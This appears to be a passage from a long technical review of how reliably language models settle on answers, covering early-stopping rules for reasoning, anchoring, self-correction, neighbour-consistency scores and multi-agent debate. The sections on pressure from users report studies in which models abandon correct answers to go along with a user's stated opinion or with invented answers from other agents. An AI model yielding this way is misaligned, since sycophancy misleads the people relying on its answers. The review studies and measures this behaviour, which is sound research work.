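The balance between the two groups depends on how often a model repeats its errors, which varies by model, subject and answer format. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova therefore recommend testing a filter on a small set of questions that have known answers and come from the subject where it will be used, and reporting the error rate among the answers it accepts.

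## Whether a fixed answer means the reasoning is finished

Liu and Wang's simplest rule and Dynasor's rule both stop a model's reasoning once several probes in a row give the same answer. This is safe only if further reasoning would not change an answer that has repeated in this way. Mo and colleagues tested this assumption in September 2026 and found that it often fails.

### One saved chain per problem

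The researchers tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In each of three runs, the model wrote one complete chain of reasoning per problem. The researchers saved this chain, made copies cut off at 64-token intervals, and added a probe to each copy. Since the original chain contained no probes, they couldn't affect its reasoning, and the researchers could test every stopping rule on the same chain.

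Each rule stops if a large enough share of the most recent probes match. The number of probes compared ranged from 1 to 30, and the required share was 60%, 80% or 100%. The rules also differed in how often they probed, how early they could stop, and whether they ignored answers that showed doubt or had an implausible format. Together these choices gave 3,520 rules.

Mo and colleagues set three standards in advance. Under the strictest, a rule could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and had to save at least 10% of the tokens, after subtracting those spent on probe answers. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, test and run. They call this preregistered, although they recorded the standards in their own files and not with an outside registry.

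### Early matches and late ones

In the earlier example from this study, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 37 on ten probes in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. A rule that stops after three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. Ten probes at this spacing span only 576 tokens, or a few hundred words of reasoning.

Such cases were common. The same model produced 1,500 chains for MATH-500, and in 1,477 of them, three probes in a row gave the same answer at some point without signs of doubt. The first such answer was correct 50.5% of the time, while the finished chains were correct 90.7% of the time. Stopping there would have saved an average of 3,301 tokens but lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points.

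Across both models and all three tests, with doubtful answers included, half of the first matches came in the first tenth of the chain. These early answers were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the chains ran to completion. The few first matches that came 40% to 60% of the way through were correct 77% of the time.

Mo and colleagues also report that agreement among probes is associated with correctness once a chain is complete. In 186 of the MATH-500 chains, every probe that produced an answer gave the same one, and 97.8% of those chains were correct. But a rule for stopping early can't use the later probes. Among all chains whose last five probes matched, 90.4% were correct. That is about the same as for finished chains in general, so this match adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

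Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) explain in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that stopping a chain changes expected accuracy by the chance that the current answer is right minus the chance that the final answer will be, both estimated at the stopping point. A run of matching answers doesn't measure either probability. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other. Stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first chain and lowers it by 25 on the second.

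### Answers that the probe produces

Mo and colleagues compared two probe wordings, which disagreed 54% of the time early in a chain and 16% of the time late in it. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer early on, both wordings should have produced it. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point over 46,360 pairs, so neither wording was simply worse.

Two of the researchers also read 134 cases in which matching probes had led to a wrong answer, and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

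- In 56.7%, the model had not yet reached an answer. On one geometry problem it answered 0 to the first 27 probes, through almost half of the chain, and later arrived at the correct −24/25.
- In 24.6%, the model had settled on a wrong answer.
- In 18.7%, the answer was a product of the probe's format. Asked what fraction of two feet is three inches, a question without options, the model answered "D" for more than two thirds of the chain.

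These cases come from one model on one test, with a low token limit and a short window. Unfinished answers are most common with short windows, so the first share would probably be smaller under stricter rules.

Zhou and colleagues also showed that the current answer can change while the final one hardly does. They took 90 points where a small model already had the right answer and inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the answer should be a specific wrong one. When they forced an answer immediately, it was correct 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

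### Asking for more matching answers

An obvious remedy is to require more matching probes in a row before stopping. Mo and colleagues varied this number and counted how often a rule stopped on an answer that the model later changed.

| Matching probes required | Stops on an answer later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 92% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 60% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
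| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

Longer runs lower the share at first, but it stops falling beyond 24 probes, and by then little of the saving is left. The 27 zeros in the geometry problem would have satisfied every rule in the table except the last.

When reasoning was stopped after 12 matching probes, 216 stops came at answers the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of them, the model would have changed a wrong answer to the right one. In 16, it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the other 45, it would have changed one wrong answer to another, so stopping saved tokens without reducing accuracy.

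Some imbalance was inevitable because about 93% of these chains ended correctly, which left few wrong endings to rescue. The count also leaves out chains that hit the token limit. Counting those chains as wrong raises the number of rescues from 16 to 57, but blocked corrections still outnumber rescues by almost three to one.

### None of the 3,520 rules passed

The table shows the three standards, the smallest loss among agreement rules that saved enough tokens, and the results for DEER, a method based on the model's confidence.

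| Largest loss allowed | Saving required | Smallest loss from agreement | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28% saved |
| 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 point lost, 30% saved |
| 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 32% saved |

Only 40 agreement rules lost one point or less, and the best of them saved 0.2% of the tokens.

This result is more fragile than one would expect from the number of rules. The researchers chose rules on a fifth of the problems, which included only six AIME problems, and gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight. Changing one AIME answer in one run therefore moves the average by 0.9 points, almost as much as the strictest limit allows. On the larger training set, 478 rules met the strictest standard, and 364 of those met it again on the final test set. When every problem had equal weight, the best rule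 within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

The comparison with DEER is better evidence, because both methods were tested on the same chains with the same weighting. DEER also met the standards on the final test set and on two further models. A few agreement rules met the two looser standards on one of those models, which was the largest in the study at 32 billion parameters. The experiments covered only competition mathematics, searched the rules with one main probe wording, and tested agreement as the sole reason to stop.

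Mo and colleagues also ran the released Certaindex rule on their chains. Its default setting requires three matching answers without signs of doubt. This setting lost 56 points with one model and 70 with the other, while saving 77% and 90% of the tokens. When eight matches were required, the rule still lost 32 points on average.

Other teams found much smaller losses. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Dynasor lost between 0.1 and 12.1 points across five models, though with three of them it saved at most 3% of the tokens or used extra ones. The losses of 56 and 70 points are therefore a reason to distrust the default setting, but they don't apply to every version of the system.

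### Measuring confidence instead

DEER considers stopping only where the reasoning changes direction, for example just before the word "Wait". It prompts the model for a trial answer at each of these points. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER then averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and stops if the average is above a threshold. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the average is 0.98, which passes a threshold of 0.97 but not one of 0.99.

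DEER therefore differs from the agreement rules both in where it may stop and in what it measures. Mo and colleagues changed one of these at a time and recorded the largest saving that cost no more than one point of accuracy:

| | Probes at regular intervals | Probes at changes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Moving the agreement rules to better places helped a little. Switching to confidence helped far more, and the combination did best.

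But the threshold has to be very high. DEER met the standards at thresholds between 0.97 and 0.995. At 0.95, the value its developers used, it lost 5.9 points and met none of the standards. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* also found that the first trial answer with a confidence above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the first three matching answers. With more reasoning, the model would have corrected 42% of the wrong answers selected by confidence and 55% of those selected by agreement.

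Models in the Qwen3 family are particularly overconfident, so for them DEER also requires the model to end its reasoning by itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and whether the model ended its reasoning by itself was the better signal.

### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

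PUMA, the method proposed in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, uses agreement only after the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. It works in three stages:

1. A small language model compares each reasoning step with the one before it and flags steps that add nothing new. The researchers trained it on about 700,000 examples of new and repetitive steps.
2. At a flagged step, the software prompts for a trial answer and measures its confidence. It then lets the reasoning continue until the next flagged step, where it prompts again.
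3. It stops if the first answer had a confidence above 0.98, the second answer matches it, and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03.

A fallback rule also ends chains that keep repeating themselves late in the reasoning.

PUMA used an average of 26.2% fewer tokens than full reasoning across five models and five tests, with about the same accuracy. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Average accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the repetition check, 2.9 without the agreement check and 6.5 without the confidence check. Checking whether answers match therefore seems to improve accuracy when other evidence already suggests that the reasoning is complete. Mo and colleagues did not test this use.

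The accuracy figures are less precise than they look because each average gives the 30 problems of one AIME contest as much weight as the 675 problems of OlympiadBench. With the same model, PUMA appeared to raise accuracy from 58.0% to 60.2%, but the whole gain came from the equivalent of four AIME problems, and accuracy on OlympiadBench fell by two points.

### Tests by other teams

Two studies from November 2026 tested similar rules on other chains. Zhou and colleagues used two DeepSeek models on MATH-500. Stopping on matching answers cut the smaller model's token use by 42%, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. With the larger model, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.3%.

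They also calculated that a perfect rule, one that knew the correct answers, would have gained only 1.8 points with the smaller model and 2.5 with the larger, while saving 39% of the tokens. Models rarely abandon a right answer. When the smaller model continued after reaching one, it lost an average of 3.6 points of accuracy. Stopping early therefore mainly saves computation and is unlikely to make answers much better.

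Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on five newer models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of them lost on mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Dynasor | Answer convergence | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.5 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.3 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.2 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
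| R1-Qwen3-8B | 12.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Average | 15.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The two methods based on agreement alone did worst on average, as Mo and colleagues' results would suggest. But DEER and PUMA also lost accuracy with every model. At its default settings, DEER lost an average of 6.0 points, close to the 5.9 that Mo and colleagues measured at a threshold of 0.95. For most methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer.

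The drop in scores was different outside mathematics and science. On two tests of factual accuracy, Dynasor lost less than one point with three of the five models, probably because long reasoning had added little there. It still lost six and eight points with the two Qwen3.5 models.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether reasoning continued in the final answer after a forced stop, using signs such as the word "wait". After very early stops, they found such signs in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. These word counts can mislead, but they suggest that some models continue their unfinished reasoning in the answer.

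### Answers that really had settled

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that in many chains the answer never changed, and that models wrote a large part of their reasoning after the last change. This finding is compatible with the results of Mo and colleagues, because only a finished chain shows where the answer last changed.

*Settle* uses finished reasoning chains as training data. The researchers probed 1,000 chains from Qwen3-4B and marked an answer as stable only if every later probe gave the same answer. They then trained the model to stop reasoning at the stable points and continue at the earlier ones. Wrong answers that met this test also counted as stable, because the rest of the chain would not have corrected them.

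On MATH-500, the trained model used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a point of accuracy, a difference small enough to be chance. It needed no probes once trained. Among unfinished chains of equal length that already had the right answer, the model's tendency to stop predicted which ones would keep that answer, with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50 before training.

The training used only mathematics problems, and the benefit varied on other benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the model saved only 13% of the tokens, with about the same accuracy. It saved 36% on AMC 2023 but lost 2.6 points of accuracy, and it saved 49% on Minerva, another set of technical problems, but lost 3.7 points.

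## Whether an answer that survives reconsideration is more likely right

When a user asks a model to look at its answer again after it has finished reasoning, how often the answer changes depends on how the user asks. In tests by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers differed 22.4% of the time between fresh calls, 8.8% when the prompt included its earlier answer and a neutral instruction, and 16.7% when the instruction was to reconsider.

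People call all three "asking again", but they test different things. A separate call makes the model start over. The neutral instruction lets it change an answer already in its context. An instruction to reconsider also implies that the answer may be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two instructions runs from 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

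### Anchoring on an earlier answer

The drop from 22.4% to 8.8% suggests that GPT-4o anchors on its own answer, favouring it partly because the answer is visible in the prompt. This is an inference, because Hao and colleagues set out to study debate, and the neutral prompt differed from the original in its instruction as well as in the visible answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions that each offered two possible latitudes for a city, and then let it change its answers. Half of the follow-up prompts showed the model's first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place. Some also contained advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to a second model.

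Without advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. The study's averages imply that it changed about 12% of the answers it couldn't see.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers to questions it could always get right, although some of those prompts also contained advice in favour of the wrong option.

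Newer commercial models also anchor on earlier answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations that already contained an answer and asked eleven models to answer again. On moral judgements, the models changed their answers far less often than if they had ignored the earlier one and drawn afresh. The researchers also planted answers that a model gave in only a minority of its own samples. The models changed a planted bare verdict about half as often as a fresh draw would have, and one with a rationale less than 40% as often.

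When a model reconsiders an answer it can see, it may keep that answer for a reason unrelated to whether it is right. Reaching the same answer again in a fresh conversation is a harder test, but a model can also pass it by making the same mistake each time.

### How often surviving answers are right

Hao and colleagues' main experiment shows whether answers that survive reconsideration are more likely to be correct. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. They then gave each copy its own answer, without the reasoning behind it, and told it to reconsider. This was a control for conditions in which the copies also saw one another's answers.

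| First answer | Kept | Changed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,466 | 452 | 76.4% |
| Wrong | 1,811 | 1,471 | 55.2% |
| All | 3,277 | 1,923 | 63.0% |

Of the 3,277 answers that survived reconsideration, 44.7% were right, compared with 23.5% of the 1,923 that the model abandoned. Surviving answers were therefore more likely to be right, though most were still wrong.

Most answers that survived reconsideration were wrong, mainly because only 36.9% of the first answers were correct. That share was low because the experiment left out every question on which all five copies agreed. Surviving one reconsideration raised an answer's chance of being right by about eight percentage points. On a test where 75% of first answers were right, it would raise that chance to about 81% if right and wrong answers each survived at the same rates as in this experiment. The rates would probably differ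 on easier questions, so this is only an illustration.

In this experiment, surviving one request to reconsider is about as informative as one check in the earlier invented example, where the chance of being right rose from 60% to 67%. Ten checks raised it to 97% in that example, but ten requests to reconsider may not do the same. The experiment included only one request, and a model that anchors on its answer may just keep repeating it.

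### Which way the changes go

When GPT-4o changed an answer, it went from wrong to right 727 times and from right to wrong 452 times. The other 744 changes replaced one wrong answer with another. So when its two answers to one of these questions differ, the second is more likely to be right (37.8% of the time, against 23.5% for the first).

When the model reconsidered, it corrected 22.2% of its wrong answers and changed 23.6% of its right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% only because many more of the first answers were wrong than right. At these rates, reconsidering would lower accuracy on any set of questions where more than about 48% of first answers were right.

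On GPQA-Diamond, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. GPT-4o changed 206 of 525 answers (39%), including 64 from wrong to right and 58 from right to wrong. With the same instruction on all 198 questions, the change rate was 16.7%. The rate was higher here because the 525 answers again came only from questions on which the copies disagreed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the rate to 47%.

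Other models changed their answers at very different rates. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Each model reconsidered only the questions on which its own copies had disagreed, so the two sets differed. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

### Self-correction without feedback

The dependence on starting accuracy helps explain an older, more pessimistic result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models received no outside information about whether they were right. The table shows accuracy before review and after two rounds.

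| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case. When a model is already right 95% of the time, reconsidering can spoil far more answers than it can fix. The losses for GPT-4 Turbo are only two or three questions out of 200, but those for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA are far too large to be chance. Llama-2's score on GSM8K after one round also varied with the wording of the request to review, from 43.5% to 58.0% across three versions.

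Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the answer key, which the experimenters had used to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, but random guessing with the same key would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that started at 75.8% and got two more random guesses among the remaining options on each question it missed would score about 88%.

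Another reported gain, on a writing task, came from a first prompt that lacked instructions included in the request to revise. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

These models are now old, and the result no longer holds for every model. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested three newer models by asking them "Are you sure?" When the first model changed an answer, the change was usually an improvement. It fixed seven answers and spoiled two, going from 169 right answers to 174. The second fixed ten and spoiled nine. The third usually made a mistake when it changed an answer, and it fell from 133 right answers to 67.

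### Pressure from a user

A user who asks "Are you sure?" seems to have doubts but gives no argument. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared such bare doubt with appeals to authority, emotion and other people's opinions. Under pressure, the two models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushing back lowers accuracy if the model initially gets more than about a quarter of the questions right.

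The most effective kind of pressure differed between the models. Bare doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on the Qwen model but worse on the Llama model.

A user can also offer an argument for a different answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. They then showed the model an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written in a separate session, without saying that anyone disagreed with its answer. Seven models, all with extended reasoning switched off, changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%.

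The length of the argument made little difference on average. Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves made all seven change their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. A model may therefore keep a right answer because it gave that answer earlier, or drop it because the argument against it appears to be the model's own.

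Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their rates can't show whether right answers survive more often than wrong ones. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on their test, even though it would also keep all its wrong answers.

Even a full count of changed answers can overstate the effect of pressure if some would have changed without it. Huang and Zhang therefore ran each conversation again without the user's challenge and subtracted the rate of change in that version from the rate with the challenge. They used 240 short moral scenarios and did not assume that any had a correct answer.

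How often the models changed their answers depended heavily on how the user challenged them. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing answers was 38.1 percentage points higher than without the challenge. When the user hesitantly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points under the confident challenge and 21.7 under the hesitant one. Across ten models, the ranking under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other.

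The same study links this kind of stability to the agreement share. Before the test, each model had answered every scenario 21 times. Models gave way much more often where those samples were split. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 91.7 percentage points more often than in the control on its ten most divided scenarios. The difference was still 17.5 points where all 21 samples had agreed. These unanimous scenarios were common enough to account for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by user opinions.

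Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have correct answers. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any new work. Counting changed answers would make both models look equally unstable.

### How far an answer should move

A user's disagreement can be good evidence, so a model that ignored it completely would also be making a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues measured how far their model's confidence should have moved. They told it how accurate the adviser was, and calculated the right confidence with Bayes' theorem. If the model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the only other option, its confidence should become

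c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, that is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer but with somewhat less confidence.

When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In the example, a shift of that size would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Advice that supported its answer moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice.

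The model overreacted most clearly when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%. With two options, that is no better than a coin toss, so the model should have ignored the advice. Yet it usually switched answers if its confidence in its first answer was below about 77%.

Anchoring partly hid this overreaction. Opposing advice changed 85.0% of answers when the model couldn't see its earlier answer and 39.2% when it could. An answer can therefore look fairly stable because these two errors partly offset each other.

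### Changes of wording and changes of substance

In the committee question, replacing "committee" with "jury" should leave the answer at 74, but asking for at least two women should change it to 34. A model that still answered 74 after the second change would be wrong, even though its answer was stable.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, edited multiple-choice questions and had a language model rate each edit from 0, for a change that shouldn't affect the reasoning, to 3, for one that clearly supports a different option. They could then measure separately whether a model keeps its answer after edits rated 0 and changes it after edits rated 3, as a good model usually should.

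The four small models that Le and colleagues tested usually changed their answers after strong edits, but they also changed them too often after negligible ones. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer after 84% of the strongest edits and roughly 15% of the negligible ones. Across models and question sets, the rate for negligible edits was often above 20%. Le and colleagues also rated an existing collection of edited reasoning steps and found that more than half of the edits were weak, so an unchanged answer after one of those edits is not evidence that a model fails to respond to changes in its reasoning.

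Rewording a question can also reveal an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked a model again the questions it had got wrong, using 30 paraphrases and varying the instructions and sampling settings. They separated the confident errors that at least one version corrected from those that no version corrected. They call the uncorrected errors confabulations, which is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one sample to the next.

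Errors that could be corrected were still hard to catch. For the typical question of this kind, only 17% of the paraphrases led to the right answer with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. If the paraphrases were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama. This fits the researchers' finding that their labels settled at about ten paraphrases. But someone without an answer key couldn't tell that the one or two unusual answers among ten were the right ones.

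Unrelated context can also shift answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true. They then asked again after giving the models 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, generally had a smaller effect.

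### Checking related facts

A model can give the same correct answer in every sample and still be misled by its context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then put made-up answers from other AI agents before each question, all confidently giving the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

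Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these facts were isolated in the model, with little related knowledge to support them. In one example, every sample from a model correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii. But when they asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital there, the model said no. After a passing mention of Queen Victoria, it named her as the co-founder instead.

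Their neighbour-consistency score measures how well a model knows the facts around an answer:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares that answer each of m related questions correctly. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of p₁ to pₘ. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.77. If the model always got one of the related questions wrong, the score would be zero.

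The researchers wrote roughly eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. They then took the facts that a model got right in every sample and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. The table shows accuracy under pressure from other agents, first when the model answered directly and then after it reconsidered.

| Model | Low score, direct | High score, direct | Low score, reconsidered | High score, reconsidered |
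|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended reasoning | 77.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

High-scoring facts held up better in every comparison, by about 10 points for direct answers. Even when the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B kept 62% accuracy on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. All these accuracies are much higher than the 33.8% from the first experiment, so that figure depends a lot on how the experiment presented the other agents' answers. The accuracies exclude refusals, which the model with extended reasoning gave more often on low-scoring facts.

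Reconsidering helped all four models, unlike in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The choice of questions explains at least part of the difference. Each model got these facts right whenever it answered alone, so a second attempt that relied less on the misleading context would nearly always be better.

High-scoring facts also tended to be better known and easier. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate the facts from 1 to 10, the median popularity rating was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones. The score may therefore partly measure how often a fact appeared in the training data.

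Calculating the score requires the correct answers to the main question and all the related ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, p and the score are both zero, but only someone who knows the right answer can calculate that. A version without an answer key could check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent, but a consistent set of false answers would pass.

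## Whether agents that come to agree have gained evidence

In a multi-agent debate, each model sees answers from other models working on the same question, so some of those answers may be right. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that many later studies follow. Several copies of a model (the agents) first answer separately. Each agent then sees the others' responses and is asked to update its answer, and this step can repeat over several rounds.

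In one of their examples, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595 and the other answered 225. After reading both solutions, the second agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

Most of their experiments used ChatGPT with three agents and two rounds:

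| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Du and colleagues reported that the agents "almost always" converged on a single, more accurate answer, sometimes even when all of them had started out wrong. They also found the agents rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

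Debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is within the margins of error, and part of the lead may have come from the software that extracted the answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. With the older extraction rule, which marked many correct responses wrong, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

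### A model of debate with no expected gain

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate might not help. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each round the agent reads a set of answers, including its own previous one, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

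Suppose an agent has a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so it has a 40% chance of answering correctly. It reads five answers, which are also right 40% of the time on average. It can therefore expect two right answers and three wrong ones, and its expected chance of being right after the update is

(2 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.4

The same is true for any numbers. If the total weight is S, the chance of being right is p, and the agent reads n answers, the expected new chance is (Sp + np) / (S + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

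In any one debate the chance usually does change. These are the possible results of the first round in the example:

| Right answers among the five | How often this happens | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 70% |

The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that the answers an agent reads are right, on average, as often as its own. This holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others. The model also leaves out the reasoning in a response, and a right answer adds as much weight as a wrong one.

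Measurements from real debates fit the theorem only partly. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds on seven tests. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four tests and fell on the other three, by 4.5 points on GSM8K, 4.6 on arithmetic and 8.9 on formal logic. A simple vote averaged 76.9% over the seven tests, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%.

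### More agreement without more accuracy

Agreement can rise even if expected accuracy stays the same. In the example, two agents match 52% of the time before the round (0.4² + 0.6²) and 54.4% of the time after it, on average. The increase comes from the spread in the last column of the table, since agents match more often when their shared chance of being right is further from 50%.

Real agents converge much more than this. In the extreme case, all five adopt the answer of one randomly chosen agent. Agreement is then 100%, but each agent is still right 40% of the time.

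The theorem is about each agent's own answer, and the accuracy of a vote can change differently. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time and all the wrong answers are the same. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If all five copy the same randomly chosen agent, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%. If they all adopt the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but the vote's accuracy stays at 68%. Debate can therefore make every agent more accurate without improving the group's decision.

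### When debate can favour the right answer

By contrast, Hu and colleagues, who designed the stopping rule for panels of judges, proved a theorem showing that debate beats an initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents the two theorems together.

In Hu and colleagues' model, each response comes from an underlying idea about the question. An agent that reads a response uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief about which idea is right. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the response is under one idea than under another.

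Take an agent working on the committee question that gives a 40% chance to subtracting the all-male committees, which is correct, and 60% to choosing a woman first. It reads three responses. Two choose a woman first, and each is twice as likely under that idea as under the correct one. The third sets out the subtraction so clearly that it is ten times as likely under the correct idea. The odds in favour of the correct idea become

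(0.4 / 0.6) × 10 / (2 × 2) ≈ 1.67

or a probability of 62.5%. If the agent had only counted answers, starting from weights of 2 and 3, its chance of being right would have fallen to 3/8, or 37.5%.

The theorem also assumes that at least one of the first responses fits the correct idea better than it fits any other idea. Hu and colleagues show that the next round is more accurate with such a response than without one. This alone doesn't contradict the result by Choi and colleagues. In the table above, the new chance of being right averages about 42% when at least one answer is right and 20% when none is, but the overall average is still 40%.

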